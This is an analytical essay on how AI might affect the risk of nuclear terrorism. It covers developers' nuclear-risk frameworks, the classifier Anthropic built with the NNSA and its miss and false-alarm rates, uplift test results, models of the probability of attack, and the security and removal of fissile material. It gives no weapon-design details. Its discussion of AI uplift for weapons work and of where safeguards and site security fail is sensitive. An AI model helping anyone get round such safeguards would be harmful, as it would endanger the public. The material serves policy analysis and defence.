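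How much AI could add to the risk of nuclear terrorism depends on how hard it is to acquire the tacit knowledge needed to build a bomb. If Bunn and Wier are right, a capable group could already find what it needed, so AI would mainly save it time, though it might also put a bomb within reach of less capable groups. If the sceptics are right, lack of know-how has been a larger barrier, and AI would increase the risk more by weakening it. People who worry little about nuclear terrorism because bombs are hard to build therefore have more reason to worry about AI than people who think building one is easier than getting the fissile material.

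AI companies have so far paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to other kinds. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading developers recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. The kinds of attack it lists are cyber, biological and chemical.

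### How OpenAI classifies nuclear risk

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its first plan for dealing with severe risks in December 2023, and tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in it as a single category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept biological and chemical capabilities as a "tracked" category but made nuclear and radiological capabilities a "research" category.

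OpenAI measures tracked capabilities whenever it releases a model that the framework covers, and it has set thresholds at which it must have safeguards ready. For research categories, it is working on descriptions of the threat and ways to test for it, and it reviews the findings periodically. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described these categories as areas that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

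The five criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the same harm in the same way with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI did not say which criterion nuclear risk failed to meet. It is very unlikely to have been severity, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

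OpenAI's later explanation suggests that measurement was at least part of the problem. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It says the company treats the nuclear threat differently from the biological one because building a working weapon requires considerable, classified expertise and faces large physical barriers, including access to fissile material and specialised equipment.

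OpenAI agrees with most scholars of nuclear terrorism about the physical barriers. Its point about classified expertise is harder to reconcile with their work, since both the Nth Country Experiment and OTA's assessment concluded that unclassified literature could be enough for a credible or crude design. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI means a dependable military weapon. But a terrorist group would not need one, so secrecy gives less protection against nuclear terrorism.

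The governance framework covers risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One of its risk categories combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. But the table of capability levels for this category gives thresholds only for biological and chemical threats, so no stated level of nuclear ability would require a particular response. The 2025 framework says only that OpenAI would heighten its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

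That earlier document defines the nuclear capability broadly. It includes significantly speeding up someone's development of, or "access to", a nuclear threat, as long as they remain undetected. Help with obtaining material would therefore count, even from a model that had no information about weapon design.

### The classifier for nuclear conversations

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to deal with the problem of secrecy. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, starting in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had then built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into benign and potentially harmful ones.

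NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing classified information, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. Anthropic then wrote test prompts, ran them through the classifier and gave the results to NNSA, whose experts checked each label. The two organizations repeated this process to improve the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that Anthropic used more than 300 prompts. They were synthetic so that Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

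In preliminary testing the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier passed the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all the prompts. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful. If the test used 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

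Real conversations are very different, because nearly everyone who discusses nuclear matters with a chatbot is a student, an engineer or someone following the news. A perfect score on 80 benign prompts is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, and even 1% would be a problem. If one nuclear-related conversation in 10,000 were harmful, then out of a million, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

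Anthropic had a similar problem when it began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier has worked well in practice, but its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

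The figures measure how well the classifier recognises a worrying conversation, not how much Claude could help the person having it. NNSA's tests of the models are relevant to that question, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the results.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier is worth much. She gave her reasons in a WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, a research group where she is chief AI scientist, she regards Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

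This is a fair criticism of any suggestion that the classifier stops Claude from leaking secrets. It is less convincing as an argument that Claude could not help, because the Livermore physicists had no secrets either and apparently produced a credible design from library sources. A model that helped a less able group do the same would be dangerous even if it contained no classified facts. People with security clearance would have to judge whether current models could do this, and a classifier is a reasonable precaution while the public does not know the answer. It also gives the company a chance to notice someone with serious intentions but unrealistic plans.

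### What recent model tests show

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has a long section on chemical and biological weapons but no corresponding section on nuclear weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

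NNSA may have tested how much AI models could help a group build a nuclear bomb, but it does its work in secret, so the public has no recent measurement for a leading model. The biological tests are the nearest substitute, and they are relevant to one of the sceptics' main points, that building a bomb takes a team of specialists.

In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team was built around a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the judges could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task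 without the model.

The model made up for most of a gap in expertise between neighbouring fields. Biology experts who tested its usefulness for weapons gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in adjacent areas. If models are as useful in nuclear engineering, a small team could cover subjects its members had not studied, which would weaken the argument that a group needs to recruit a specialist for each one.

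A model would probably help less with a bomb. The participants in the exercise were trained scientists who only had to produce plans, not make anything. Biology also has an enormous open literature, while governments have kept much of the practical experience of nuclear weapons secret for eighty years. A model cannot learn from unpublished reports, and it is a poor substitute for an experienced machinist.

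The testers also found that the model made serious mistakes. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Its plans tended to be optimistic and to understate practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew the subject usually caught the errors, while others were more likely to build on them. A group that relied on a model to build a bomb because it lacked experts would struggle to notice such errors, and could lose its only fissile material through a single one.

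## What it means to call material the strongest barrier

Calling fissile material the strongest barrier to nuclear terrorism could mean four things. It could mean that a plot is most likely to fail at the step of getting the material. It could mean that the material's scarcity limits the number of bombs, however many groups know how to build one. It could mean that governments can guard the material more easily than they can stop any other part of a plot. Or it could mean that the spread of information, including through AI, weakens this barrier less than it weakens the others.

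Writers on nuclear terrorism often shift from one of these claims to another, but one can be true while another is false. If guards everywhere became careless, stealing material might become easier than building a bomb from it. Even then, no group could build a bomb without the material, and governments would still know where to send better guards.

### Who makes which claim

When the National Academies committee called obtaining HEU the hardest step, it was making a claim about likelihood. Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, illustrates the same idea by giving a group a 20% chance of getting material in any one attempt, a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, thinks the odds are very poor at several steps and does not single out material. These steps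 include keeping bribed insiders loyal, assembling a skilled and devoted team, and getting through manufacture without a serious mistake.

Potter's *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists* quotes Graham Allison of Harvard on this limit: "no nuclear material, no nuclear bomb". Material is necessary for an attack, but so are other steps, such as delivering the bomb. Material differs because a bomb uses it up, so only one group can use a given lot of uranium, while any number can copy a design.

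The claim about policing depends on knowing where the material is. Bunn points out that the owners of nuclear material know this, whereas stolen material could be anywhere. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), which he wrote with Anthony Wier, therefore calls for governments to lock down every kilogram of HEU and plutonium. Even Mueller, who thinks an attack is extremely unlikely, considers it sensible to secure the stocks.

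In the law review article *National Insecurity*, Chesney (1997) combines the claims about policing and information. He adopts a rule from the Harvard law professor Philip Heymann that prevention should concentrate on whichever steps governments can make most difficult for terrorists at a reasonable cost. He argues that censorship would achieve little because the technical knowledge is in public literature and the internet has spread it further. He does not consider money, equipment or transport serious obstacles either, which leaves material as the "only real obstacle".

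That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Chesney shows that publication has weakened secrecy about bombs more than it has weakened the physical security around uranium. He does not show that a group with uranium would find the remaining steps easy, and the evidence on know-how suggests that most groups would find them difficult.

### More groups or more material

The difference between the claim about likelihood and the claim about limits matters most if AI makes more groups capable of building a bomb. An example with invented numbers shows why.

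Suppose four groups could build a bomb and each makes one attempt per decade. In each attempt, a group has a 10% chance of getting enough material, a 50% chance of building a working bomb from it and a 40% chance of delivering the bomb. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 10% × 50% × 40%, or 2%. Four attempts per decade then produce an average of 0.08 attacks per decade, or one every 125 years.

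The risk changes in proportion to each of the three chances, so doubling the chance of success at the hardest step has the same effect as doubling it at the easiest. But the hardest step has the most room to get easier. No chance can exceed 100%, so delivery could become at most 2.5 times as likely, while getting material could become ten times as likely.

Now suppose that AI increases the number of capable groups from four to forty. If each makes its own attempt with the same 2% chance of success, the average number of attacks rises tenfold, to 0.8 per decade. The chance of at least one attack in a decade rises from about 8% to 55%.

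This calculation assumes that ten times as many groups would obtain material ten times as often, so if the four groups together obtain enough for a bomb 0.4 times a decade, forty would obtain it four times. But the number of thefts may depend on other things, such as how many employees are willing to steal and how closely anyone watches them. If enough material for a bomb gets out only 0.4 times a decade, whatever the demand, groups can build at most 0.4 bombs a decade on average. Forty groups would compete for the same material as four, and the average would stay at 0.08 attacks a decade.

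Even with a fixed supply, extra groups can increase the number of attacks if some of the material that escapes would otherwise never reach anyone able to use it. If three-quarters of it stays with thieves who never find a capable buyer, four groups cause 0.02 attacks a decade, and additional groups could raise that to 0.08.

| Invented case | Attacks per decade, 4 groups | Attacks per decade, 40 groups |
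|---|---|---|
| Chain: each group makes its own attempt to get material | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Bottleneck: 0.4 escapes a decade, all reaching a capable group | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Bottleneck: 0.4 escapes a decade, a quarter reaching a capable group at first | 0.02 | up to 0.08 |

AI could also make each group better at building a bomb. If it raised the chance of success at that step from 50% to 100%, the number of attacks would double in every row of the table. Scarce material therefore protects well against an increase in the number of groups, but much less well against an AI system that helps whichever group has the material.

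The known thefts fit the bottleneck better than the chain. Bunn wrote in 2006 that terrorists did not appear to have instigated any of the confirmed thefts, and that no known case of stolen HEU or plutonium seemed to have involved a real buyer. If thieves steal first and look for buyers later, more terrorist groups could lead to more sales without necessarily leading to more thefts. Bunn also warns that the known cases may be misleading, because the police may never catch the thieves who have real buyers.

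Demand for nuclear material could also create supply. Levi has suggested that intelligence agencies might buy up material to keep it from terrorists, and Potter notes that this might draw more thieves into the trade. A large increase in serious buyers could have the same effect. More material would then escape custody as the number of groups seeking it rose, and the difficulty of getting material would become a weaker barrier.

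*Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, reports that ISIS has circulated a guide to AI tools and gives in-person training, and that Boko Haram in Nigeria has used AI to plan attacks and design explosive devices. These devices are conventional weapons, and a group that has learned to make better ones is still far from a nuclear bomb.

New groups would probably also be weaker than the existing ones. Bunn expects minor groups to add little to the total risk because they are unlikely to succeed. In the chain example, if each of the 36 new groups had a tenth of an original group's chance of success, the risk would roughly double instead of rising tenfold.

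### Why Mueller and Bunn are so far apart

Mueller lists twenty obstacles in what he considers the most likely scenario, in which a group bribes insiders to steal HEU. Seven concern finding, stealing and moving the material, eight concern building the bomb in secret, and five concern getting it to the target and setting it off. He gives the group a 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle, which he regards as absurdly generous, and so gets an overall chance of one in 1,048,576. If the chance at each obstacle is one in three, the overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion. With the 50% figure, a hundred attempts would together have only about one chance in 10,000 of producing an attack, and he thinks a dozen attempts is more realistic.

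Bunn assumes that two groups are capable of a serious attempt and that each has a 30% chance of making one in a given year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. A group may turn to outsiders, insiders, the black market or a state. The table gives the chances he assigns.

| Route to the material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
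| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The contributions add up to the 20% chance of getting material. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of building a bomb and the 70% chance of delivering it gives a 5.6% chance of success per attempt. That amounts to a 3.4% chance of a successful attack per year, or 29% over a decade.

Bunn's figure per attempt is about 59,000 times Mueller's, and much of the gap comes from the number of steps. Twenty equally likely steps would each need an 87% chance of success to give Bunn's 5.6%. Bunn and Mueller therefore differ mainly over whether a serious group would manage tasks such as setting up a workshop unnoticed about half the time or nearly nine times in ten, and nobody has data that would settle this.

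Mueller's result also depends on how he divides up the plot. He acknowledges that he could have split some obstacles into two or three. Adding five steps this way, each at even odds, would make the calculated chance of success 32 times smaller without making the task any harder. His list also can't show which stage is hardest. At even odds, a group has one chance in 128 of completing the seven steps for material and one in 256 of completing the eight for building, so building looks harder only because it has one more step.

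Multiplying the chances is correct only if success at one step makes success at the next no more likely. Mueller tried to choose independent steps. He accepts that some may be related, but thinks that correcting for this would hardly affect his conclusion. But the effect could be large. Suppose that one group in ten is highly competent and has a 90% chance of success at each step, while the other nine each have about a 46% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%. However, the competent group would have a 12% chance of completing all twenty steps, so a group picked at random would have about a 1.2% chance. That is more than ten thousand times Mueller's estimate.

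A group's odds also improve if it can retry steps that fail. With two tries at each even-odds step, it would have about one chance in 315 of completing the plot. Some failures, such as an arrest, would end the plot, but a group might recover from others, such as a scientist declining to join.

These problems undermine Mueller's number more than his general point, which is that a long plot can be very unlikely to succeed even when every step is possible. Bunn's inputs are guesses as well, and he invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of building a bomb and the chance of success on each route to the material lowers his estimate of the risk over a decade from 29% to 8%.

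Twenty years have passed since Bunn published his model, and no terrorist has used a nuclear bomb. At a constant risk of 3.4% a year, the chance of twenty years without such an attack was about one in two, so the record is weak evidence for or against his figure. It is strong evidence against some higher forecasts. Mueller quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion in the next nineteen years was less than 2%.

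Some participants in the debate think the exact probability matters little. Lewis noted in *More Nuclear Terrorism* that Levi and Allison agreed on this during a debate about how likely an attack was. Levi thought even a small chance of catastrophe was worth worrying about, and Allison treated risk as probability times consequences. Mueller replies that some probabilities are low enough to ignore even for a catastrophe, and suggests that one in a million per attempt may be among them. His argument depends on that low estimate being roughly right, and the arithmetic gives little reason to rely on it.

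### Levi's case for defences at every stage

Michael Levi argues in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) that terrorists have to succeed at every stage of a plot, so governments have to stop it at only one. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, a summary of a talk he gave, Levi started from the IRA's statement after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984 that it needed to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Levi argued that nuclear terrorists, like Thatcher, need to be lucky repeatedly.

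Several modest defences can therefore be as effective as one very good one. A plot with four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 41% of the time. If governments reduce each of those chances by a quarter, to 60%, the plot succeeds 13% of the time.

Defences can also deter a group. Potter describes Levi's comparison with the drug trade. By one official American estimate, 10–15% of the cocaine leaving South America for the United States in 2004 never got through the transit zone. Traffickers can absorb such losses because they send many loads. A group with enough material for a single bomb might not accept the same odds, particularly as many terrorist organisations seem to dislike operations that are likely to fail.

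Bunn has much less faith in defences that come after a theft. The material is compact and hard to detect, and smugglers can choose routes that nobody monitors. He compares relying on the American border to a football team defending on its own goal line, with the line thousands of kilometres long.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Levi also puts security at the source first. He expects source security to make the later defences more effective when it fails. One reason it might, according to Mueller, is that an owner who notices a loss at once can prompt an international search and the offer of a reward.

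Levi doubts that governments can guard nuclear material as securely as the gold at Fort Knox. As Potter explains, officials know exactly how much gold is there, and almost none of it leaves. The figures for highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium are much less certain, and operators often move significant quantities between sites.

Bunn's equations can also show counterterrorism reducing the risk about as much as guarding material does. He considers security improvements that halve the chance that a theft succeeds, cut the success of black-market purchases by 40% and deter a fifth of attempts. These reduce the risk over a decade from 29% to 14%. He also considers counterterrorism that eliminates a fifth of the groups and lowers the others' chance of success by 40%. His article gives 9.4% for this policy, but it mistakenly uses the yearly risk where the equation calls for the risk per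 attempt. The correct figure is about 15%.

The case for concentrating on material therefore depends on which improvement is cheaper and more certain to work. Bunn's point about location is a good argument for this focus, since governments can find a storage site much more easily than they can find a secret group.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without this barrier. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom supposes that Szilard had also discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

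Szilard would have struggled to keep the secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and any inventive science student could eventually have worked it out. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the researchers they dismissed would have speculated about the reason until some guessed it. Banning the materials would have been no easier, because civilisation depends on metal, and pieces of glass would have lain around for years. Among billions of people, some would always have wanted to destroy a city, and Bostrom expects that many cities would have been lost.

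He uses the story to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

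The changes would have to address three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would choose mass destruction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The "easy nukes" thought experiment supports the claims about policing and information. Governments can guard a limited number of HEU stores, but not all the world's glass. They also cannot make people forget a discovery, so control over a rare material can last longer than a secret.

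The story removes nearly every barrier at once, so it does not show that material has been the decisive one in real history. Someone who could make a bomb from household objects would need no specialists, no workshop, little money and no long conspiracy. A fair test would be to imagine that HEU was freely available but the rest of the work was as hard as it is now.

Bostrom's variation, "moderately easy nukes", is closer to that test. In it, five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb with a yield of a few thousand tonnes of TNT. He thinks most cities might escape destruction in such a world, and that it might not count as vulnerable in his sense. But the threat from a well-resourced group such as Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001 would increase substantially.

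Bunn's model allows a rough numerical version of the same test. If every group that tried to get material succeeded, and nothing else changed, the risk of an attack within a decade would rise from 29% to 86%. The risk would rise to 60% if building a working bomb were certain instead, and to 39% if delivery were. On Bunn's guesses, material is the largest of the three barriers but far from the only important one. The 86% may understate material's importance, because freely available material would probably tempt more groups to try.

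## How stocks are guarded and reduced

Governments can keep fissile material from terrorists by guarding it or getting rid of it. Guarding has to work every day for as long as the material exists, whereas a site that has shipped out all its HEU and plutonium has nothing left that a bomb maker could use. But governments want to keep most of their stocks for weapons, naval reactors or fuel, so they will need to guard them well for decades even if every removal programme succeeds.

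### Protecting a site

A well-protected store has several layers of security. Alarms and cameras detect an intruder, and fences, walls and vaults slow him down until armed guards arrive. Each layer depends on the others. A vault door that takes an hour to break through is of little use if nobody knows that someone is attacking it.

Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, wrote that the risk of theft from a site depends on how much material it holds, how usable that material is, how good the security is, and how capable the likely thieves are. Security that was adequate in Canada might be far too weak in Pakistan, where he thought armed attackers and disloyal staff were much greater dangers. He believed a few sites with weak security and capable adversaries accounted for most of the world's risk.

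Most governments guard material more strictly the more useful it would be in a bomb. Bunn supports this, but objects to rules that sharply reduce security at an arbitrary threshold. American regulators, for example, waived costly protection for material they considered radioactive enough to deter theft. Bunn cites studies at the US national laboratories that found radiation at that level would not stop a thief.

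Material accounting is the nuclear version of stocktaking. Operators measure what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and investigate any discrepancy. This is fairly easy with numbered items such as fuel elements, but much harder at a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Such plants also rely on seals, cameras and radiation detectors at the exits. Accounting has a poor record of detecting theft. According to Bunn, nearly all the known thefts went unnoticed until police seized the material.

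Insiders already have passes and know the routine. They appear to have committed all but one of the documented thefts of HEU or plutonium that Bunn reviewed, and the outsider in the remaining case had inside help. Operators therefore vet their staff, require two people to be present when anyone handles sensitive material, and ask employees to report colleagues who behave suspiciously. Vetting does not protect against coercion. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank after kidnapping the families of two managers, who used their keys together to open the vault.

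Many countries neglect even the simpler measures. NTI (2026) found that only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious activity, and only 12 require a yearly cybersecurity assessment. Thirty-three hold joint exercises between site guards and outside responders such as the police, and 21 of those do so every year. In 2014 someone sabotaged a Belgian power reactor, causing about €30 million of damage. Investigators spent seven years confirming that an insider was responsible, but never had enough evidence to charge anyone.

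### The former Soviet stockpile

The largest effort to secure nuclear material began when the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia.

The programme and its successors also worked on stores of HEU and plutonium. Bunn describes Russian sites in the 1990s with gaping holes in their fences and no detector to catch someone leaving with plutonium in a briefcase. By 2009 the United States had spent billions of dollars on nuclear security in Russia, and he judged that the worst of these defects were generally gone, though he still worried about corruption and insider theft. Across the former Soviet Union and elsewhere, American-funded work had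 greatly improved security at scores of sites and removed all the potential bomb material from dozens more.

Nobody outside Russia can now tell how well those improvements have lasted. Even when cooperation was good, Russian law prevented Russian experts from giving Americans detailed assessments of remaining weaknesses. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin, 2024) explains that since the 2015 fiscal year, Congress has barred spending from the main US nonproliferation budget on certain work in Russia, though it allows waivers. In 2006, the US and Russian governments founded a forum on preventing nuclear terrorism, which grew to 89 members but stopped work after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States and Romania set up a replacement, but NTI reports that Russia, China and India are not members.

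In Kazakhstan, the United States removed the material altogether. The Soviet Union had left about 600 kg of HEU at a metallurgical plant there, enough for some 20 bombs. The Kazakh government agreed to give it up, and in an operation called Project Sapphire, an American team spent several weeks secretly packing it. Military aircraft flew it to the United States in November 1994, and trucks then took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

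A far larger quantity left Russia as a commercial product. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia took 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons programme and mixed it with uranium of very low enrichment to make fuel for power reactors. Each kilogram of HEU yielded nearly 30 kg of fuel, and reversing the blending would require an enrichment plant. American utilities bought the fuel over two decades, and for much of that time it generated about a tenth of US electricity. The last shipment arrived in 2013.

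At 90% enrichment, 500 tonnes of HEU is equivalent to 18,000 significant quantities. That is about 40% of the amount of HEU that remains in the world today, and no other programme has removed nearly as much. Russia took part because it earned billions of dollars. However, the quantity removed is a poor measure of how much the purchase reduced the risk of terrorism. The Kazakh uranium was less than one eight-hundredth as much, but a single bomb needs only a few dozen kilograms. If Bunn is right that the worst-protected sites account for most of the danger, emptying one of them could reduce the risk more than removing much more material from a well-guarded site.

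### Taking HEU out of civil use

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied HEU fuel to research reactors around the world. Many were at universities and institutes that had never expected to guard bomb material. Many held too little HEU for a bomb, but Bunn warned that terrorists had shown they could attack several sites at once.

Converting such a reactor means replacing its fuel with uranium enriched to less than 20%. Each fuel element then has to hold more uranium to provide the same amount of uranium-235, so engineers have had to develop denser fuels. In 2006 specialists still doubted whether the most powerful research reactors could run on the new fuel. NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) says they have since largely settled the question for newly built reactors.

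Makers of molybdenum-99, which hospitals use in millions of diagnostic procedures a year, have stopped using HEU entirely. Around 2000 they used 40–50 kg of it a year. In 2012 governments promised that the major producers would stop using it by 2015. The producers missed that date, but all of them have since converted.

Over the past two decades, 25 countries have got rid of all their HEU or separated plutonium. The number of facilities with HEU fell from 131 in 2007 to 85 in 2022, according to NTI's *Strengthen Norms Against Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2023). Ukraine shipped out its HEU more than a decade ago, so neither army has had to fight near a stockpile of it. Unlike better fences, removal protects against events that nobody foresaw.

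Progress on the remaining cases is slow. Only two facilities converted or shut down between 2020 and 2022. When specialists met in Oslo in March 2026 to review progress, no country had eliminated its civil HEU in eight years. Venezuela, which few people knew had any HEU, shipped out the last of it soon afterwards. Norway may follow, as the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes a plan to ship mobile equipment there to blend down the country's remaining HEU.

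### Summits and treaties

In April 2009 President Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders and officials from 47 countries met in Washington the next year for the first Nuclear Security Summit. Three more followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. At the summits, governments mostly made voluntary promises, such as returning HEU to its supplier or converting a reactor, and the next summit served as a deadline.

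The meetings coincided with rapid progress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014) lists seven countries that eliminated or greatly reduced their weapons-usable material in the two years to January 2014: Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam. Some of these removals would probably have happened without the summits, since the United States already had programmes to take back HEU. But clearances became rare once the summits stopped, which suggests that the summits helped.

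The summits did not create an institution that could continue the work. Before the third summit, NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, pointed out that nuclear security had no common international standards, no body with the power to oversee it and no way to hold countries to account. Rohlfing (2014) said many governments regarded it as purely their own business. Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, and nobody has organised another.

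The physical protection convention is the nearest thing to a common legal standard. The original 1980 treaty mainly requires countries to protect nuclear material while it crosses borders. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended this requirement to material that a country uses, stores or moves at home, and added protection against sabotage. The amendment took effect only in 2016, once two-thirds of the parties had ratified it. As of September 2026, 47 countries had not ratified it, according to NTI.

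A country without fissile material can still weaken the amended convention by staying out, because thieves might hide there or carry stolen material through it. But universal membership would not guarantee good security, because the convention sets out principles and leaves each government to decide how much protection is enough, with no inspectors to check. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to provide "appropriate effective" security for nuclear weapons and related materials, but it also does not specify what that means in practice. The parties to the amended convention will hold a review conference in 2027, and the IAEA is preparing to revise its more detailed guidance, which is voluntary unless a country writes it into law or an agreement.

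### What the NTI Index can and cannot see

The NTI Index began in 2012, when NTI counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. The count fell to 25 by 2014 and 22 by 2023 (NTI, 2023), and it was still 22 in 2026. Seven of the ten departures came in the first two years. A country can leave the list while keeping less than a kilogram, and NTI says elsewhere that 24 countries still have some material.

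When fewer countries hold the material, thieves have fewer places to try, but the number of holders doesn't measure how much material remains. According to NTI's 2023 figures, the world's HEU stock had fallen by 150 tonnes since 2015, but by only 3 tonnes since 2019. NTI's *Cap and Eliminate Civil Stockpiles of Separated Plutonium* puts the civil plutonium stock at 371 tonnes, up 55 tonnes since 2012. IPFM's estimate is lower, but both organisations have recorded growth in France. The 55-tonne increase is almost 6,900 significant quantities, probably far more than the ten countries that left the list gave up between them.

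Governments have never tried as hard to reduce plutonium stocks as HEU stocks. NTI's *Mitigating Security Risks from Separated Plutonium* (2018) notes that programmes to reduce HEU had run for some four decades and that plutonium had no equivalent. Reprocessing companies separate plutonium deliberately, as part of a fuel business that their governments support, so reducing the stock would mean changing energy policy.

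NTI counts material and also scores how well countries look after it, using five groups of indicators: the amount of material and number of sites, security and control measures, international commitments, domestic laws and regulators, and risks such as corruption and armed conflict. The median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 edition of its Index. According to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*, that was the first fall in the Index's history.

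In 2026 the scores of Russia and the United States dropped sharply. NTI attributes Russia's decline mainly to its suspension of international cooperation and its production of more weapons-usable material. The American drop was the largest any country has had between editions. NTI attributes it mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence, though the United States has also suspended some international cooperation. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair, gave some of the agency's authority to the Department of Energy and required the White House to review its draft rules.

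The lower score is better understood as a warning about civil sites than as evidence that America's bomb material has become correspondingly easier to steal. The commission licenses civil plants, whereas most American HEU and plutonium belongs to the weapons and naval programmes, which have their own security. A regulator that answers to the White House may find it harder to impose expensive security on an industry the White House wants to expand.

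Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commission will stop leading mock attacks on commercial power plants by 2028. Operators will run the drills while the commission observes. This change matters more for sabotage than for theft, because ordinary power-reactor fuel is a poor target for thieves. It would matter for theft too if operators of plants with plutonium or HEU got the same arrangement.

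A more basic limitation is that the Index's researchers work from public sources, such as laws, official reports and interviews with experts. NTI also invites governments to comment on the preliminary results. These sources can show whether a country requires background checks, but not whether anyone carries them out properly or whether a particular guard takes bribes. Countries keep such details secret, for good reason. Bunn wrote in 2009 that no country or institution had a comprehensive database of how well each site was protected. A country with a respectable score could still have one badly protected building, which would be enough for a thief.

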